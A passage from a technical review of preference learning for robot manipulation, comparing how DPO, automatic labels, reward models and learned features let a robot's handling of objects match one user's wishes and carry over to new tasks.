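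Those few minutes produced thousands of comparisons. The system cuts each takeover into overlapping windows of ten actions and pairs each window with the actions the frozen policy would have taken from the same starting point. At 30 actions a second, an unbroken 3-second takeover yields 81 pairs. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 81 separate judgments. The system also labels the human's action as better in every pair, although nobody compares the two.

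The robot improved most from the first episodes. Average success rose from 69 per cent to 78.5 per cent with ten episodes, 87 per cent with 30 and 90.5 per cent with 50. When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels, success fell to 63.5 per cent, below the original 69 per cent, so wrong labels can make a working policy worse.

Steering needed two penalties as well as the comparisons. One limits how strongly the preference model can push an action, and the other discourages it from pushing at all near the actions in 50 expert demonstrations. Without these penalties, the strongest steering that ran stably gave 69 per cent success, no better than the original policy. Using the same preference model to choose the best of five unsteered candidates worked slightly better than steering with the penalties, at 92 per cent.

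Much of the benefit also came from training on the right action rather than from comparing it with the wrong one. Imitating the takeovers alone raised success by 15.5 points, to 84.5 per cent, compared with a gain of 21.5 points for PreferenceFlow. Imitation didn't help in Xia and colleagues' experiments, possibly because they trained on whole trajectories, including some of the robot's own mistakes, while Tang and colleagues used only the human's part.

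Both studies used interventions to correct failures. Ana could also intervene in a successful delivery to show how she prefers it done, but the robot would have to treat her takeover as a preference rather than a sign of failure. Some users, including many with paralysis, may also be unable to guide an arm by hand.

### Labels without people

A company can avoid human labelling by scoring actions automatically. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, did this for a vision-language-action model. The model proposes several actions for the same camera image, and the system forms pairs from the better- and worse-scoring ones for DPO. The score is

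$$-\text{(predicted distance from the goal)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(distance from the demonstrated action)}$$

The first distance is between an image of the goal and the prediction of a *world model*, a network that predicts how an action will change the scene. Suppose the model predicts that action A will end 4 units from the goal and action B will end 3 units from it, while A is 2 units from the demonstration and B is 6. A scores −5 and B scores −6, so A becomes the preferred action even though B is predicted to end closer to the goal.

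On SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to match real robots, this raised average success from 77.9 to 82.8 per cent. When the test varied the lighting, backgrounds and textures, the gain was only 1.2 points. On a real arm, success over 13 tasks rose from 57 to 70 per cent.

The best scoring rule differed between simulation and the real arm. In simulation, distance from the demonstration alone gave 81.2 per cent, most of the improvement, but on the real arm it gained less than one point. Hung and colleagues suggest that real tasks have several good solutions, so a robot shouldn't always copy one recorded path. The combination that did best on the real arm used an image from a few steps ahead as its goal, but it gained only 1.1 points in the first simulated test. Because the headline gains come from different scoring rules, a company that had to choose one beforehand might see less improvement.

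Vision-language models can also label pairs of segments, given an instruction such as "open the door". *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the model the first, middle and last frames of each segment. The model describes and compares the segments in response to one prompt, and a second prompt turns that response into a label. Using only three frames keeps labeling affordable, but they can miss important events. If the robot dipped the cup towards the laptop three seconds into a 12-second delivery, frames at 0, 6 and 12 seconds wouldn't show it.

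In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) combined a cheaper image-matching model with human feedback. They used much the same filter as in their 2026 work to pick out doubtful cases for people to label. On five Meta-World tasks, the method matched PEBBLE's results with a budget of 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000, which saves about 83 minutes at 5 seconds per label. After adapting the image-matching model on one task, such as closing a window, they needed only 500 labels for a related one, such as opening it.

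Without any human labels, however, the robot achieved no meaningful success, and filtering the automatic labels barely helped. People's answers also became less useful as the policy changed. When Ghosh and colleagues adapted the image-matching model using only human labels, success rose and then fell, because those labels described an earlier, worse policy. They prevented the decline by also training the model to infer which action led from one camera image to the next, which requires no labels.

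These automatic labels can help a robot learn what counts as a successful delivery, but they contain little information about how Ana wants it done. An image of the cup at its destination looks the same after a high lift as after a low one. If the person who recorded the demonstrations carried cups at 10 cm, a score based on distance from those demonstrations penalizes a 20 cm lift. Ana could add "keep the cup well above my laptop" to the instruction, but that wouldn't specify whether she would wait four seconds or eight for another 10 cm of height.

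Asking people only in doubtful cases doesn't solve this. Suppose the vision-language model consistently rates the shorter, lower path higher, and the reward model has learned to do the same. Their labels match, so the filter accepts the label without Ana's input, although she would have disagreed. It is safer to use automatic labels to teach the robot to deliver the cup without spilling, and to ask Ana about height and time even when the models are confident.

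## When do preferences learned from large datasets carry over to new tasks?

The company's 28 hours of labelling would be a much better bargain if the result also applied to soup bowls, vases and trays. How likely that is depends on how much changes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a simulated benchmark for robots that follow personal preferences, and their tests correspond to three levels of transfer:

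| Level | What changes | Example for a robot that learned to carry cups high over Ana's desk |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | Objects move slightly | The cup starts 5 cm further left |
| New layout or new task | One of the two | The same cup on a kitchen counter, or a bowl of soup on Ana's desk |
| Both at once | Layout and task | A bowl of soup on a kitchen counter |

At every level, the robot can drop the soup, or deliver it safely but carry the bowl too low. Suppose that 40 of 100 deliveries in a new kitchen arrive, and that the robot carried the bowl high, as Ana wants, in 30 of those. Ana gets what she wants in 30 per cent of all deliveries, but in 75 per cent of those that arrive, so the preference carried over fairly well. The robot mainly needs practice delivering soup, and more preference labels wouldn't help much.

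### Preference tuning on new objects and wordings

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied a trajectory-level version of the DPO loss to OpenVLA and tested the result on tasks outside the tuning data. No person compared any trajectories. A vision-language model split each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and a language model wrote cost functions for each stage. The score of a trajectory τ is

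$$\lambda_1\log\pi(\tau)+\lambda_2\prod_i e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

where C_i is the cost of stage i, the last factor is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise, and the λs are weights. With stage costs of 0.2 and 0.5, the product is e^(−0.7), or about 0.50.

The first term is the log-probability of the trajectory under the policy, so it favours what the robot already tends to do. That may make training more stable, but it would work against Ana. A lift that the policy makes once in 1,000 attempts scores 6.9 points lower on this term than one it makes nearly every time, before multiplying by λ₁.

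In each round, GRAPE has the current policy attempt a range of tasks and ranks the attempts at each one. It then pairs each of the best m attempts with each of the worst m, so with m = 5, ten attempts give 25 pairs. The next round starts from the updated policy, so GRAPE learns from new attempts with computed labels rather than from a fixed dataset.

In simulation, success rose on unfamiliar variants of the tasks as well as on familiar ones:

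| Test | Success after tuning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 43% | 17.5 |
| Unseen objects | 41% | 9 |
| Unseen sizes and shapes | 42% | 15 |
| Unseen instructions | 47% | 21 |

On a real arm, Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials over 30 tasks, some familiar and some with new objects, backgrounds, actions or wordings. Average success was 50 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the same model after supervised training only and 39 per cent for DPO on single steps. (Their headline gain of 58 per cent on unseen tasks is relative to the starting rate.)

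Much of the gain may come from learning what failure looks like. In simulation, the supervised model succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time on average and the full method 43 per cent. When the researchers paired a random success with a random failure and ignored the other terms, average success was 35 per cent, so the contrast between success and failure alone accounts for nearly half the improvement.

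GRAPE can also change how the robot works. A version tuned for safety cut the collision rate on the real arm from 53 to 30 per cent, and one tuned for efficiency cut the average number of steps from 142 to 126. The efficient version collided slightly more often than the original model, and the safe one took slightly longer. These figures don't separate familiar tasks from new ones. The tests on unseen tasks measured only success, so they don't show whether a robot that learned to be careful with cups is also careful with soup.

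### How much of the loss is just task failure?

Li and colleagues measured whether a robot completed a task separately from how it did so. Their benchmark has 37 preferences of three kinds. Motion preferences concern the path, such as "move higher" or "speed up". Skill preferences concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User profiles affect which object the robot chooses, such as a dairy product. The preference is written into the robot's instruction. A scripted planner generated the roughly 40,800 demonstrations.

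Each rollout gets a mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference, and the mark counts only if the robot completes the task. Before any training on preferences, the VLA π0.5 completed 97.5 per cent of the motion tasks but averaged 24 per cent for preference satisfaction. A rollout that completes the task but ignores the preference therefore seems to get a mark of about ¼.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences. They tested it on the trained layouts, and on the same tasks and preferences in layouts it hadn't seen:

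| Kind of preference | Satisfaction, trained layouts | Satisfaction, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 85% | 43% |
| Skill | 77% | 27% |
| User profile | 85% | 21% |
| All | 82% | 28% |

Most of the fall in preference satisfaction, from 82 to 28 per cent, came from the robot failing at the task more often. Its success rate fell from 85 per cent on the trained layouts to 37 per cent on the new ones. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average mark per completed task, which fell from 97 to 76 per cent. The lower success rate alone would have reduced satisfaction to 36 per cent, and the lower mark alone would have reduced it to 64 per cent.

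The results also differed by kind of preference. For skill preferences, the average mark per completed task was still 94 per cent on new layouts, so a robot that managed to move the mug nearly always held it the right way. For user profiles, the average was 61 per cent. These comparisons probably overstate the transfer a little, since the robot may have succeeded mostly in new layouts that resembled the old ones.

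Li and colleagues found that, with a fixed total of about 2,250 demonstrations, spreading them over five layouts worked better on the trained layouts than concentrating them on two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without any preference also helped, even when the number of layouts stayed the same. They suggest that such examples help the robot separate the preference from the scene. If every demonstration at Ana's desk shows a high lift, the robot can learn to lift high whenever it is at that desk and ignore the words "move higher". That shortcut fails if the data also include a few ordinary lifts at the same desk.

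Performance on unseen layouts improved as the researchers added data, but they added layouts and demonstrations together, so the trend doesn't show which mattered more. Performance remained poor when both the layout and the task changed.

The mix of training data also affected how well the robot handled new wordings. One test replaced "speed up" with "Guests will use them immediately." A model trained only on preference demonstrations reached 43 per cent satisfaction on such prompts, while one trained on a mixture of these and the original benchmark's ordinary demonstrations reached 70 per cent. But the mixture lowered satisfaction on motion preferences, the kind Ana has, from 85 to 66 per cent. Training on the ordinary tasks first and the preferences afterwards was worse overall, with only 52 per cent success on tasks without a preference, compared with 91 per cent for the mixture.

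The robot learned by imitating demonstrations whose instructions stated the preference, without any pairwise labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about DPO. A policy tuned by DPO would face the same difficulty with unfamiliar layouts, but comparisons might teach it more or less than demonstrations do about how to perform a task.

### Learning the new task without losing the preference

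If the robot mostly fails because it can't handle soup, the company could record some soup deliveries and fine-tune the policy on them. But Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on a new task taught the robot the task but also made it ignore the preference.

Their remedy is to train one network on the original tasks both to follow instructions such as "grasp low" and to answer questions about short demonstration clips, such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" The company then records demonstrations of the new task in both styles, without labelling them. A frozen copy of the network labels the style of each one, and the policy trains on the new demonstrations with those labels in its instructions.

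In simulation, Hong and colleagues studied five preferences with two options each, such as a high or low grasp and a wide or narrow detour around an obstacle. For each preference, the robot trained on 200 labelled demonstrations of each of eight tasks, then on 100 unlabelled demonstrations of a task with new objects. Its preference recogniser labelled 96 per cent of the unlabelled demonstrations correctly. An ordinary vision-language model, which was given only the camera frames and not the arm's position, labelled 52 per cent correctly, hardly better than guessing.

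They examined two of the preferences in more detail, the place where the robot puts an object down and the height of its grasp:

| Training on the new task | Success, placement | Success, grasp | Preference followed, placement | Preference followed, grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Demonstrations without labels | 69% | 95% | 52% | 50% |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 66% | 92% | 50% | 55% |
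| Demonstrations with the recogniser's labels | 86% | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| Ten demonstrations with correct labels | 81% | 91% | 75% | 86% |
| All 100 demonstrations with correct labels | 84% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Each test asked for both options equally often, so a robot that ignores the request still satisfies it about half the time. The 52 and 50 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning therefore mean that the robot had stopped responding to the preference. It had followed the preference on the new task quite well before this training, so the preference had carried over by itself and the fine-tuning removed it.

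The row with ten labelled demonstrations is encouraging for a company willing to do a little manual work. Labelling ten clips by hand takes a minute or two, and the results were close to those with automatic labels, although the robot learned from a tenth as many demonstrations.

Tests on a real robot arm transferred preferences from carrying objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl around one, and from air hockey to billiards. The preferences were for a near or far path in the first pair of tasks and a direct or bank shot in the second. Each new task again came with 100 demonstrations. The robot followed the requested preference in 21 of 40 trials with ordinary fine-tuning and in 37 of 40 with the new method. It completed the task about equally often, in 36 and 38 trials respectively. So a real robot can keep a preference across different movements without anyone labelling preferences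 for the new task.

However, labels can't create a behaviour that is missing from the data, such as a high soup delivery, unless the robot learned it elsewhere. The method also handles only the named options it was trained on, so it can't represent Ana's trade-off between height and time. The labels identify styles but don't rank them, so the company would still have to ask Ana which one she wants.

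### Combinations that nobody demonstrated

A robot could also produce new behaviour by combining what it learned from different examples. Torne and colleagues make this possible by collecting separately named qualities, such as speed and smoothness. Their reward model gives each trajectory a separate score for each quality, and the policy trains with those scores as part of its input. To get a fast, smooth delivery, the user requests high scores for both qualities.

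One experiment used a simulated task where a robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Annotators compared 100 pairs of trajectories on both speed and choice of peg, giving 200 labels. When asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy trained on these labels succeeded every time and took 253 steps on average. A policy trained on 200 judgments of overall quality took 392 steps. The first policy could also place the nut quickly on the left peg without retraining, by changing the requested scores for speed and peg.

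The policy clearly went beyond its demonstrations, but only on one small task, and the simulated robot received exact positions instead of camera images. The method also adds the policy's own rollouts to its data between rounds, and these may have supplied some of the examples that the demonstrations lacked.

Other attempts to combine preferences were less successful. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences separately, then asked for both together. It satisfied the request 25 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent on the conditions it had trained on. They also trained a policy on one preference alone and on both together, then asked for the other alone. The robot completed the task in 37.5 per cent of attempts and never followed the preference. When Hong and colleagues included all four combinations of release height and placement in the demonstrations, their robot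 followed both preferences 94 per cent of the time. For now it seems safer to demonstrate the important combinations than to rely on the network to generalize to them.

### Reward models that judge unfamiliar robots

Another option is to transfer a reward model instead of the policy. If the model works across many tasks, it could score each attempt as the robot practises with soup. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given an instruction and a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better.

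They generated the comparisons automatically, in three ways. They ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, and a video that matches the instruction above a video of a different task. They also ranked a video that runs forwards above a copy with part of the action reversed. For example, a video of a cup moving steadily towards the table ranks above one in which the cup moves towards the table and then away again.

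Liang and colleagues collected 976 test trajectories at three institutions, with six kinds of body, three of which were absent from the training data. They measured how well the model's scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The model scored 0.64, and the best earlier model scored 0.50. If there are no ties, this means the model put 82 per cent of pairs in the right order and the earlier one 75 per cent.

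The researchers also trained versions without some of the components. The simulation column below shows results for models trained on a small set of simulated attempts and tested on other simulated tasks. The last column shows results for models trained on the large dataset.

| Training | τ on new simulated tasks | τ on unfamiliar real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
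| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped the model judge new situations, even when it was trained only on successful demonstrations and artificial failures. Adding real failures to the training data helped further. Pretraining on ordinary images and text mattered even more. A network trained on the same robot data without this pretraining scored 0.01 on the real scenes.

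The model's better judgments also helped a robot learn. On a real arm, a pretrained policy's success on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent after at most 45 minutes of practice with the model's rewards, compared with 55 per cent using the best earlier reward model. People had to reset the scene but didn't score anything. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with the new model and didn't improve with the earlier one.

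The model measures whether the robot is completing the task, which doesn't help Ana. In every successful demonstration, the training target for progress rises evenly from start to finish, whether the cup travels high or low. Liang and colleagues also show the model eight frames of each video regardless of its length, so that it can't use length as a clue to quality. This is sensible for judging success, but Ben cares about delivery time.

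The company could use the model to teach the robot to deliver soup, then train a smaller reward for height and speed. It might also fine-tune the large model on human preferences. Fine-tuning on a separate dataset of robot failures and corrections, with about 11,000 trajectories, raised τ from 0.44 to 0.79. Fine-tuning the underlying vision-language model in the same way reached only 0.07, so the large model had learned something reusable from the robot comparisons. But the test measured success and failure, so it is only weak evidence about personal taste.

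### Does an implicit reward carry over less well?

DPO learns only an implicit reward, so there is no separate reward model to transfer to a new task. In language models, this implicit reward tends to generalise less well than an explicit reward model.

There is a plausible reason to expect the same in robots. Suppose both methods learn from the same cup comparisons and rank every pair of cup deliveries correctly. To rank two soup deliveries, an explicit reward model needs to detect which bowl travelled higher. DPO's implicit reward instead adds up how much tuning changed the probability of each action. If carrying a bowl takes a different grip and different arm movements, tuning on cups may have barely changed the probabilities of those actions, and the two deliveries would get similar scores. The explicit model can also score new rollouts with soup so that the policy can improve on them,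 whereas a policy tuned once by DPO isn't trained on new rollouts.

An explicit reward model can also fail in new scenes. If it learned to judge a cup's height by how close the cup is to the top of the camera image, its rewards may be wrong when the camera moves. Its advantage depends on whether its inputs and pretraining help it recognise height in general.

The evidence from robots is limited and mixed. The implicit reward did better in Chen and colleagues' experiments with nuts and rope, but they tested it only on the tasks the robot had trained on.

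Hong and colleagues' results fit the language-model pattern better. Their recogniser and policy share one network and learned from the same tasks. On the new tasks, the recogniser identified the placement preference in 90 per cent of demonstrations and the grasp-height preference in all of them. Before any training on those tasks, the policy followed the placement preference in 80 per cent of its attempts and the grasp-height preference in 88 per cent. Recognising a preference seems to have carried over somewhat better than acting on it, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the recogniser watched clean demonstrations while the policy had to act in unfamiliar states. Also, neither was trained by DPO.

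Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort. They could train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same cup comparisons, then check which one better predicts which soup delivery in a pair people prefer. If both are right about 80 per cent of the time, 400 test pairs would measure each accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. The robot wouldn't have to learn to carry soup first, because the pairs could come from recordings.

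### What kind of variety the data need

Comparisons have one advantage over demonstrations. If both trajectories in a pair show the same desk, any score the reward model gives to the desk adds equally to both and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the desk alone can't account for Ana's choice. But the model can still learn the wrong rule about when height matters. Suppose people prefer high lifts in 500 comparisons at desks with laptops and low, fast lifts in 500 comparisons at kitchen counters without them. The labels fit "lift high near laptops" and "lift high at desks" equally well. The two rules predict different preferences at a counter with a laptop on it, and another 10,000 comparisons from the same two scenes wouldn't show which rule is right.

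The company therefore has to vary the laptop and the furniture independently, but it doesn't need every combination if their effects add up. Five yes-or-no features give 32 scenes, but six well-chosen ones are enough to estimate the five effects and a baseline. Torne and colleagues' pegs are the smallest example, with three of the four combinations demonstrated and the fourth inferred. If the effects depend on each other, as when height matters only near a laptop, the dataset must include scenes that show that dependence.

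The robot's behaviour should also vary within each scene, with high and low lifts, fast and slow ones, and some failures. Rho and colleagues' bowl-carrying robot was easier to adjust when its demonstrations varied more in height. For preferences to transfer, the same contrasts have to appear in many scenes, because a robot that has seen high lifts at only one desk may associate them with that desk.

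If the company can collect 2,000 comparisons, it should spread them across many scenes rather than use them all on cups at one desk. Labelling 50 comparisons in each of 40 scenes would take the same time and give the robot far more evidence about which features of a scene should change how it moves. Recording the scenes would take longer, since someone has to rearrange the furniture 40 times.

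## When does what one user taught carry over to new tasks?

Ana won't answer questions about 40 rearranged scenes. After perhaps 15 answers about coffee at her desk, she will expect the robot to carry a plate sensibly too. That is too few answers to show which parts of a scene matter. The robot can reuse her answers for the plate only if it describes both tasks with features that mean the same thing in each.

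Height above the table is such a feature. Suppose one path for the plate is 15 cm higher and 6 seconds slower than another. Ana's weights add 3 points for every 10 cm of height and subtract half a point for every second, so the higher path scores 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points more. The robot can then predict that she would choose it 82 per cent of the time, without asking her anything about plates.

A score learned on joint positions may not carry over to a new task. Suppose the arm has two 40 cm segments and its shoulder is level with the table. With the upper arm pointing 60 degrees up and the forearm sloping 21 degrees down, the hand is 57 cm out and 20 cm high. If the plate is closer to the robot, the forearm might slope 45 degrees down, which puts the hand 48 cm out and only 6 cm high. If training on coffee deliveries produced a score that favours a 60-degree upper arm, both positions get the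 same score. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* gives an example from robot gestures, where fear and excitement have very similar joint positions but look quite different to people.

Even a preference about height can fail to carry over if the robot measures height from the floor. Suppose Ana likes the cup best at 20 cm above a 75 cm desk, and the robot learns to aim for 95 cm above the floor. On a 90 cm kitchen counter, it would carry the cup 5 cm above the surface. A simple weighted sum avoids this problem because the furniture's height cancels when the robot compares motions over the same surface.

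### When two features always vary together

Suppose the robot also has a feature for distance from the laptop, and every path it shows Ana passes straight over the laptop. Each extra 10 cm of height then adds 10 cm of distance as well. Her answers depend only on the sum of the two weights, so they can't show how to divide the 3 points between them. Now the robot has to carry soup along a path with the laptop far off to one side, where lifting the bowl higher hardly changes its distance from the laptop. The table shows how often Ana would choose a path that is 10 cm higher and 4 seconds slower:

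| Points per 10 cm of height | Points per 10 cm from the laptop | Prediction for coffee | Prediction for soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0 | 3 | 73% | 12% |

All three sets of weights fit the coffee answers equally well. If the robot keeps only one best-fitting set, it may carry the soup too low with no warning that something is wrong. If it keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead, it can detect that its predictions for soup range from 12 to 73 per cent and ask Ana before it starts.

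*CRED* tackles the problem earlier, by changing the scene in the questions. It samples sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best path under each. It then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different simulated scenes, for example with objects moved around the table, to find the one that gives the most informative pair. For Ana, it could slide the simulated laptop to one side, where weights that favor height and weights that favor distance from the laptop would produce different paths. The method learned rewards more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, but it can vary only the parts of the scene that its designers made adjustable.

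### Features designed by hand

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, introduced *coactive learning* for robot arms. The robot proposes a path, and the user responds with one that is slightly better. She can pick it from a ranked list on a screen or move one point of the path, by hand or with a mouse. The update is very simple:

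$$w\leftarrow w+\phi(\text{improved path})-\phi(\text{proposed path})$$

Suppose the weights start at zero, with height measured in units of 10 cm and time in units of 4 seconds. Ana replaces the robot's first path with one that is 10 cm higher and 4 seconds slower. Both weights become 1, so the robot wrongly learns that she prefers slower paths as well as higher ones, and its next path is high and slow. She replaces that path with one that is just as high but 8 seconds faster, and the weight on time falls to −1. The robot needs several different corrections because each one changes the weight on every feature that differs between the two paths, including those Ana didn't mean to change.

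Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, prove that the robot's average shortfall over T rounds is at most

$$\frac{2C\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

plus a term for corrections that help too little. Here w\* is the user's true weights, C limits the size of the features, and α is the share of the possible improvement that each correction achieves. If her corrections are half as good, the same guarantee takes four times as many. Each round can be a different task, because one set of weights serves them all. The proof requires the user's score to be a weighted sum of the features, however, so the designer has to choose them well.

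Jain and colleagues describe objects by six properties: heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. For each combination of a carried object's property and a nearby object's property, the robot learns four weights, one for each measurement of relative position. That makes 144 weights, and another 75 cover the arm's posture, the object's tilt and its distance from surfaces. Coffee and soup are both hot liquids, so what the robot learns about carrying coffee near a laptop also applies to soup.

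The experiments covered 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, using expert ratings of 3,400 trajectories. The robot first learned from similar tasks, then faced a new object (such as a cup instead of a bowl), new surroundings, or both. In all three cases, it initially ranked trajectories better than a robot without earlier training. Changing both the object and the surroundings was hardest. With enough corrections, the untrained robot caught up, so earlier teaching mainly spared the user the first few corrections on each task.

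Naming the features was easier than setting their weights. On household tasks, a planner with hand-written preferences chose paths that averaged 44 per cent of the best available rating. The coactive method, which learned each task from scratch, averaged 85 per cent over 20 rounds of feedback.

Seven students also trained real robots on ten tasks. They made about three selections from the list and two direct corrections per task, and the five who trained the checkout robot took an average of 5.5 minutes per task. Those five rated their own robot's paths 3.8 out of 5 and the paths other users had taught 3.6. Two of them preferred the other users' paths. The robot may therefore have learned mostly what everyone wants, such as keeping knives away from people. Such preferences should transfer well, but they don't distinguish one user from another.

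### Features learned from people

Designers can miss features that matter to users, so *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns features by showing people three trajectories and asking which two are most similar. The robot then uses these features to learn different people's preferences on different tasks. Two users who disagree about whether high or low paths are better may still agree that two high paths are alike and a low one is different. This gives similarity questions an advantage over preference questions, because both users' answers can train the same features.

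*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* gets similar information from the behaviours its participants tried or ignored. It forms triplets of two behaviours from one group and one from the other, and trains a network to reduce

$$\max\left[d(\text{same group})-d(\text{different groups})+\alpha,\;0\right]$$

where d is the squared distance between two behaviours' features and α is a margin. If the two distances are 0.4 and 0.9 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart.

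Twenty-five participants each tried about 73 images, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. To test the features learned from people's choices, 42 new people each ranked five behaviours at a time, ten times. With eight features per behaviour, the estimated weights' average alignment with the user's true preference (where 1 is perfect) was 0.32 for images, 0.44 for sounds and 0.28 for head movements, compared with 0.27, 0.27 and 0.21 for the best features learned without people's choices.

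Features based on people's choices did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but usually only when combined with a standard method that learns to reconstruct the behaviour. They came first on their own once. In a separate test of predicting rankings of head movements, a network with random parameters did as well as these features. The experiment shows that features can carry over to new people, but it didn't test a new task, since the robot was still signalling its state while finding items.

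### Rules in words

Language is another source of shared features, because words such as "liquid" or "light-coloured" already apply to many objects. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used this for a robot that tidies rooms. A user might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new objects. When the model worked from the same examples without writing a rule first, it put black socks in the drawer.

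The benchmark had 96 scenarios with 4 to 10 example placements each, and 672 placements of new objects in total:

| What the language model used | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 46% |
| The examples | 79% |
| The examples and its own summary | 91% |
| A summary written by a person | 98% |

The model was a version of GPT-3, and newer ones would probably write better summaries. Its most common mistake was to list the example objects instead of finding a category. A real robot put 85 per cent of 240 objects in the right place. It located 92.5 per cent of them, recognised 95.5 per cent of those, and carried out 96.2 per cent of the chosen movements. These rates multiply to 85 per cent, so the failures came from seeing and handling the objects, and the rules gave the right container every time.

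Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare these placements with those of a method that matched each new object to the most similar example. People preferred the rule-based placements in 47 per cent of cases and the matching method's in 19 per cent. However, they judged the placements against preferences written into the benchmark, not their own habits at home.

Those rules determine where objects go. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to how a robot moves. A language model turns an instruction into a small program that estimates the probability F that an action will satisfy the user. The planner multiplies F by Q, the estimated probability that the action will succeed, whereas many other methods add the two. A plan with Q = 1 and F = 0.3 scores higher than a plan with 0.6 for both if the values are added (1.3 to 1.2), but lower if they are multiplied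 (0.30 to 0.36). Multiplying therefore makes the planner less likely to choose a plan that will probably succeed but probably won't satisfy the user.

In the user study, a robot handed screwdrivers to 18 people, 16 of whom had experience with robots. Seventeen preferred a version that offered the handle first over one that considered only whether the handover would work. The participants then gave their own instructions, and 12 of the 18 preferred the result to the prepared version. In simulation, the language model wrote programs for 15 rearrangement tasks after seeing three of the other tasks as examples. All 45 attempts produced a program that ran, but vague instructions, such as to place an object "as far left of the table as possible", caused problems.

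This shows the system can interpret new requests, though it doesn't learn anything reusable about the user. Ana could store the sentence "keep hot liquids well above my laptop" and have the robot apply it to soup, but she would still have to answer a few comparisons about height and time.

### What the user studies leave out

Very few user studies from 2025 or 2026 measure whether one person's preference carries over between tasks. The studies with the most relevant tests changed other things:

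| Study | What was new in the test | Whose preferences counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Objects, surroundings or both | Expert raters' |
| *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* | People | The new users' own |
| Wu and colleagues | Objects | Those written into the benchmark |
| Thumm and colleagues, user study | Instructions | The users' own |
| Hong and colleagues | Objects and kinds of movement | Those the researchers requested |

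The setup in *Improving through Interaction* would suit the missing test. The study compared ways of eliciting preferences by having participants teach a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon. With similar data, researchers could fit a person's weights using markers and see how well they predict the same person's rankings for cups. They should also predict those rankings using other people's weights. If these work just as well, the robot has learned how most people like to receive objects, but little about the individual.

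### When preferences depend on the task

A robot that learned from Ana's answers about coffee that higher is better would carry eggs badly. Jain and colleagues give the example of an egg carton, which should stay close to the surface below because eggs are fragile. Their features give fragile objects their own weights, so keeping eggs low doesn't contradict what Ana said about coffee. But the robot can't learn those weights from her coffee answers, so it should ask her about eggs.

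Ana's wishes may also vary within one task. She might want a full cup held high above the laptop but not care how high an empty one is. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that her underlying preference for safety stays the same, and only the importance of a feature changes. Their robot learns *calibrated features*, which adjust each original feature to the situation. It shows the user two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. She can also answer that they are equal. If she says that every distance from a cold stove is equally acceptable, the robot learns to give them all the same value.

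The robot then applies the preference weights to the adjusted features. If every height gets the same value when the cup is empty, Ana's 3 points per 10 cm no longer affect the choice, and the robot takes the fast, low path. It doesn't need to ask her again how she trades off height against time.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated users and a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. In tests where the situation affected one feature, the robot first asked 100 questions about that feature, then learned ten new trade-offs. The method needed a tenth as many preference answers as one that learned shared features from many training preferences, and was up to 15 per cent more accurate with 5 to 10 answers. Ana would answer about 100 questions over six or seven tasks at 15 each, so the initial 100 are worth asking only if many tasks follow or if users can share the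 results. Sharing has limits, because 12 people in a study differed on how the situation should affect the robot's behaviour.

### When preferences change or don't fit the features

If Ana buys a waterproof cover for her laptop, she may start to care more about speed. A robot that assigns a very high probability to her old weights will adapt slowly. Suppose it considers only Ana's original weights and Ben's, and has asked her about the pair from the start of the report 30 times. If she now answers as Ben would, it will take about 36 more answers on average to offset the first 30.

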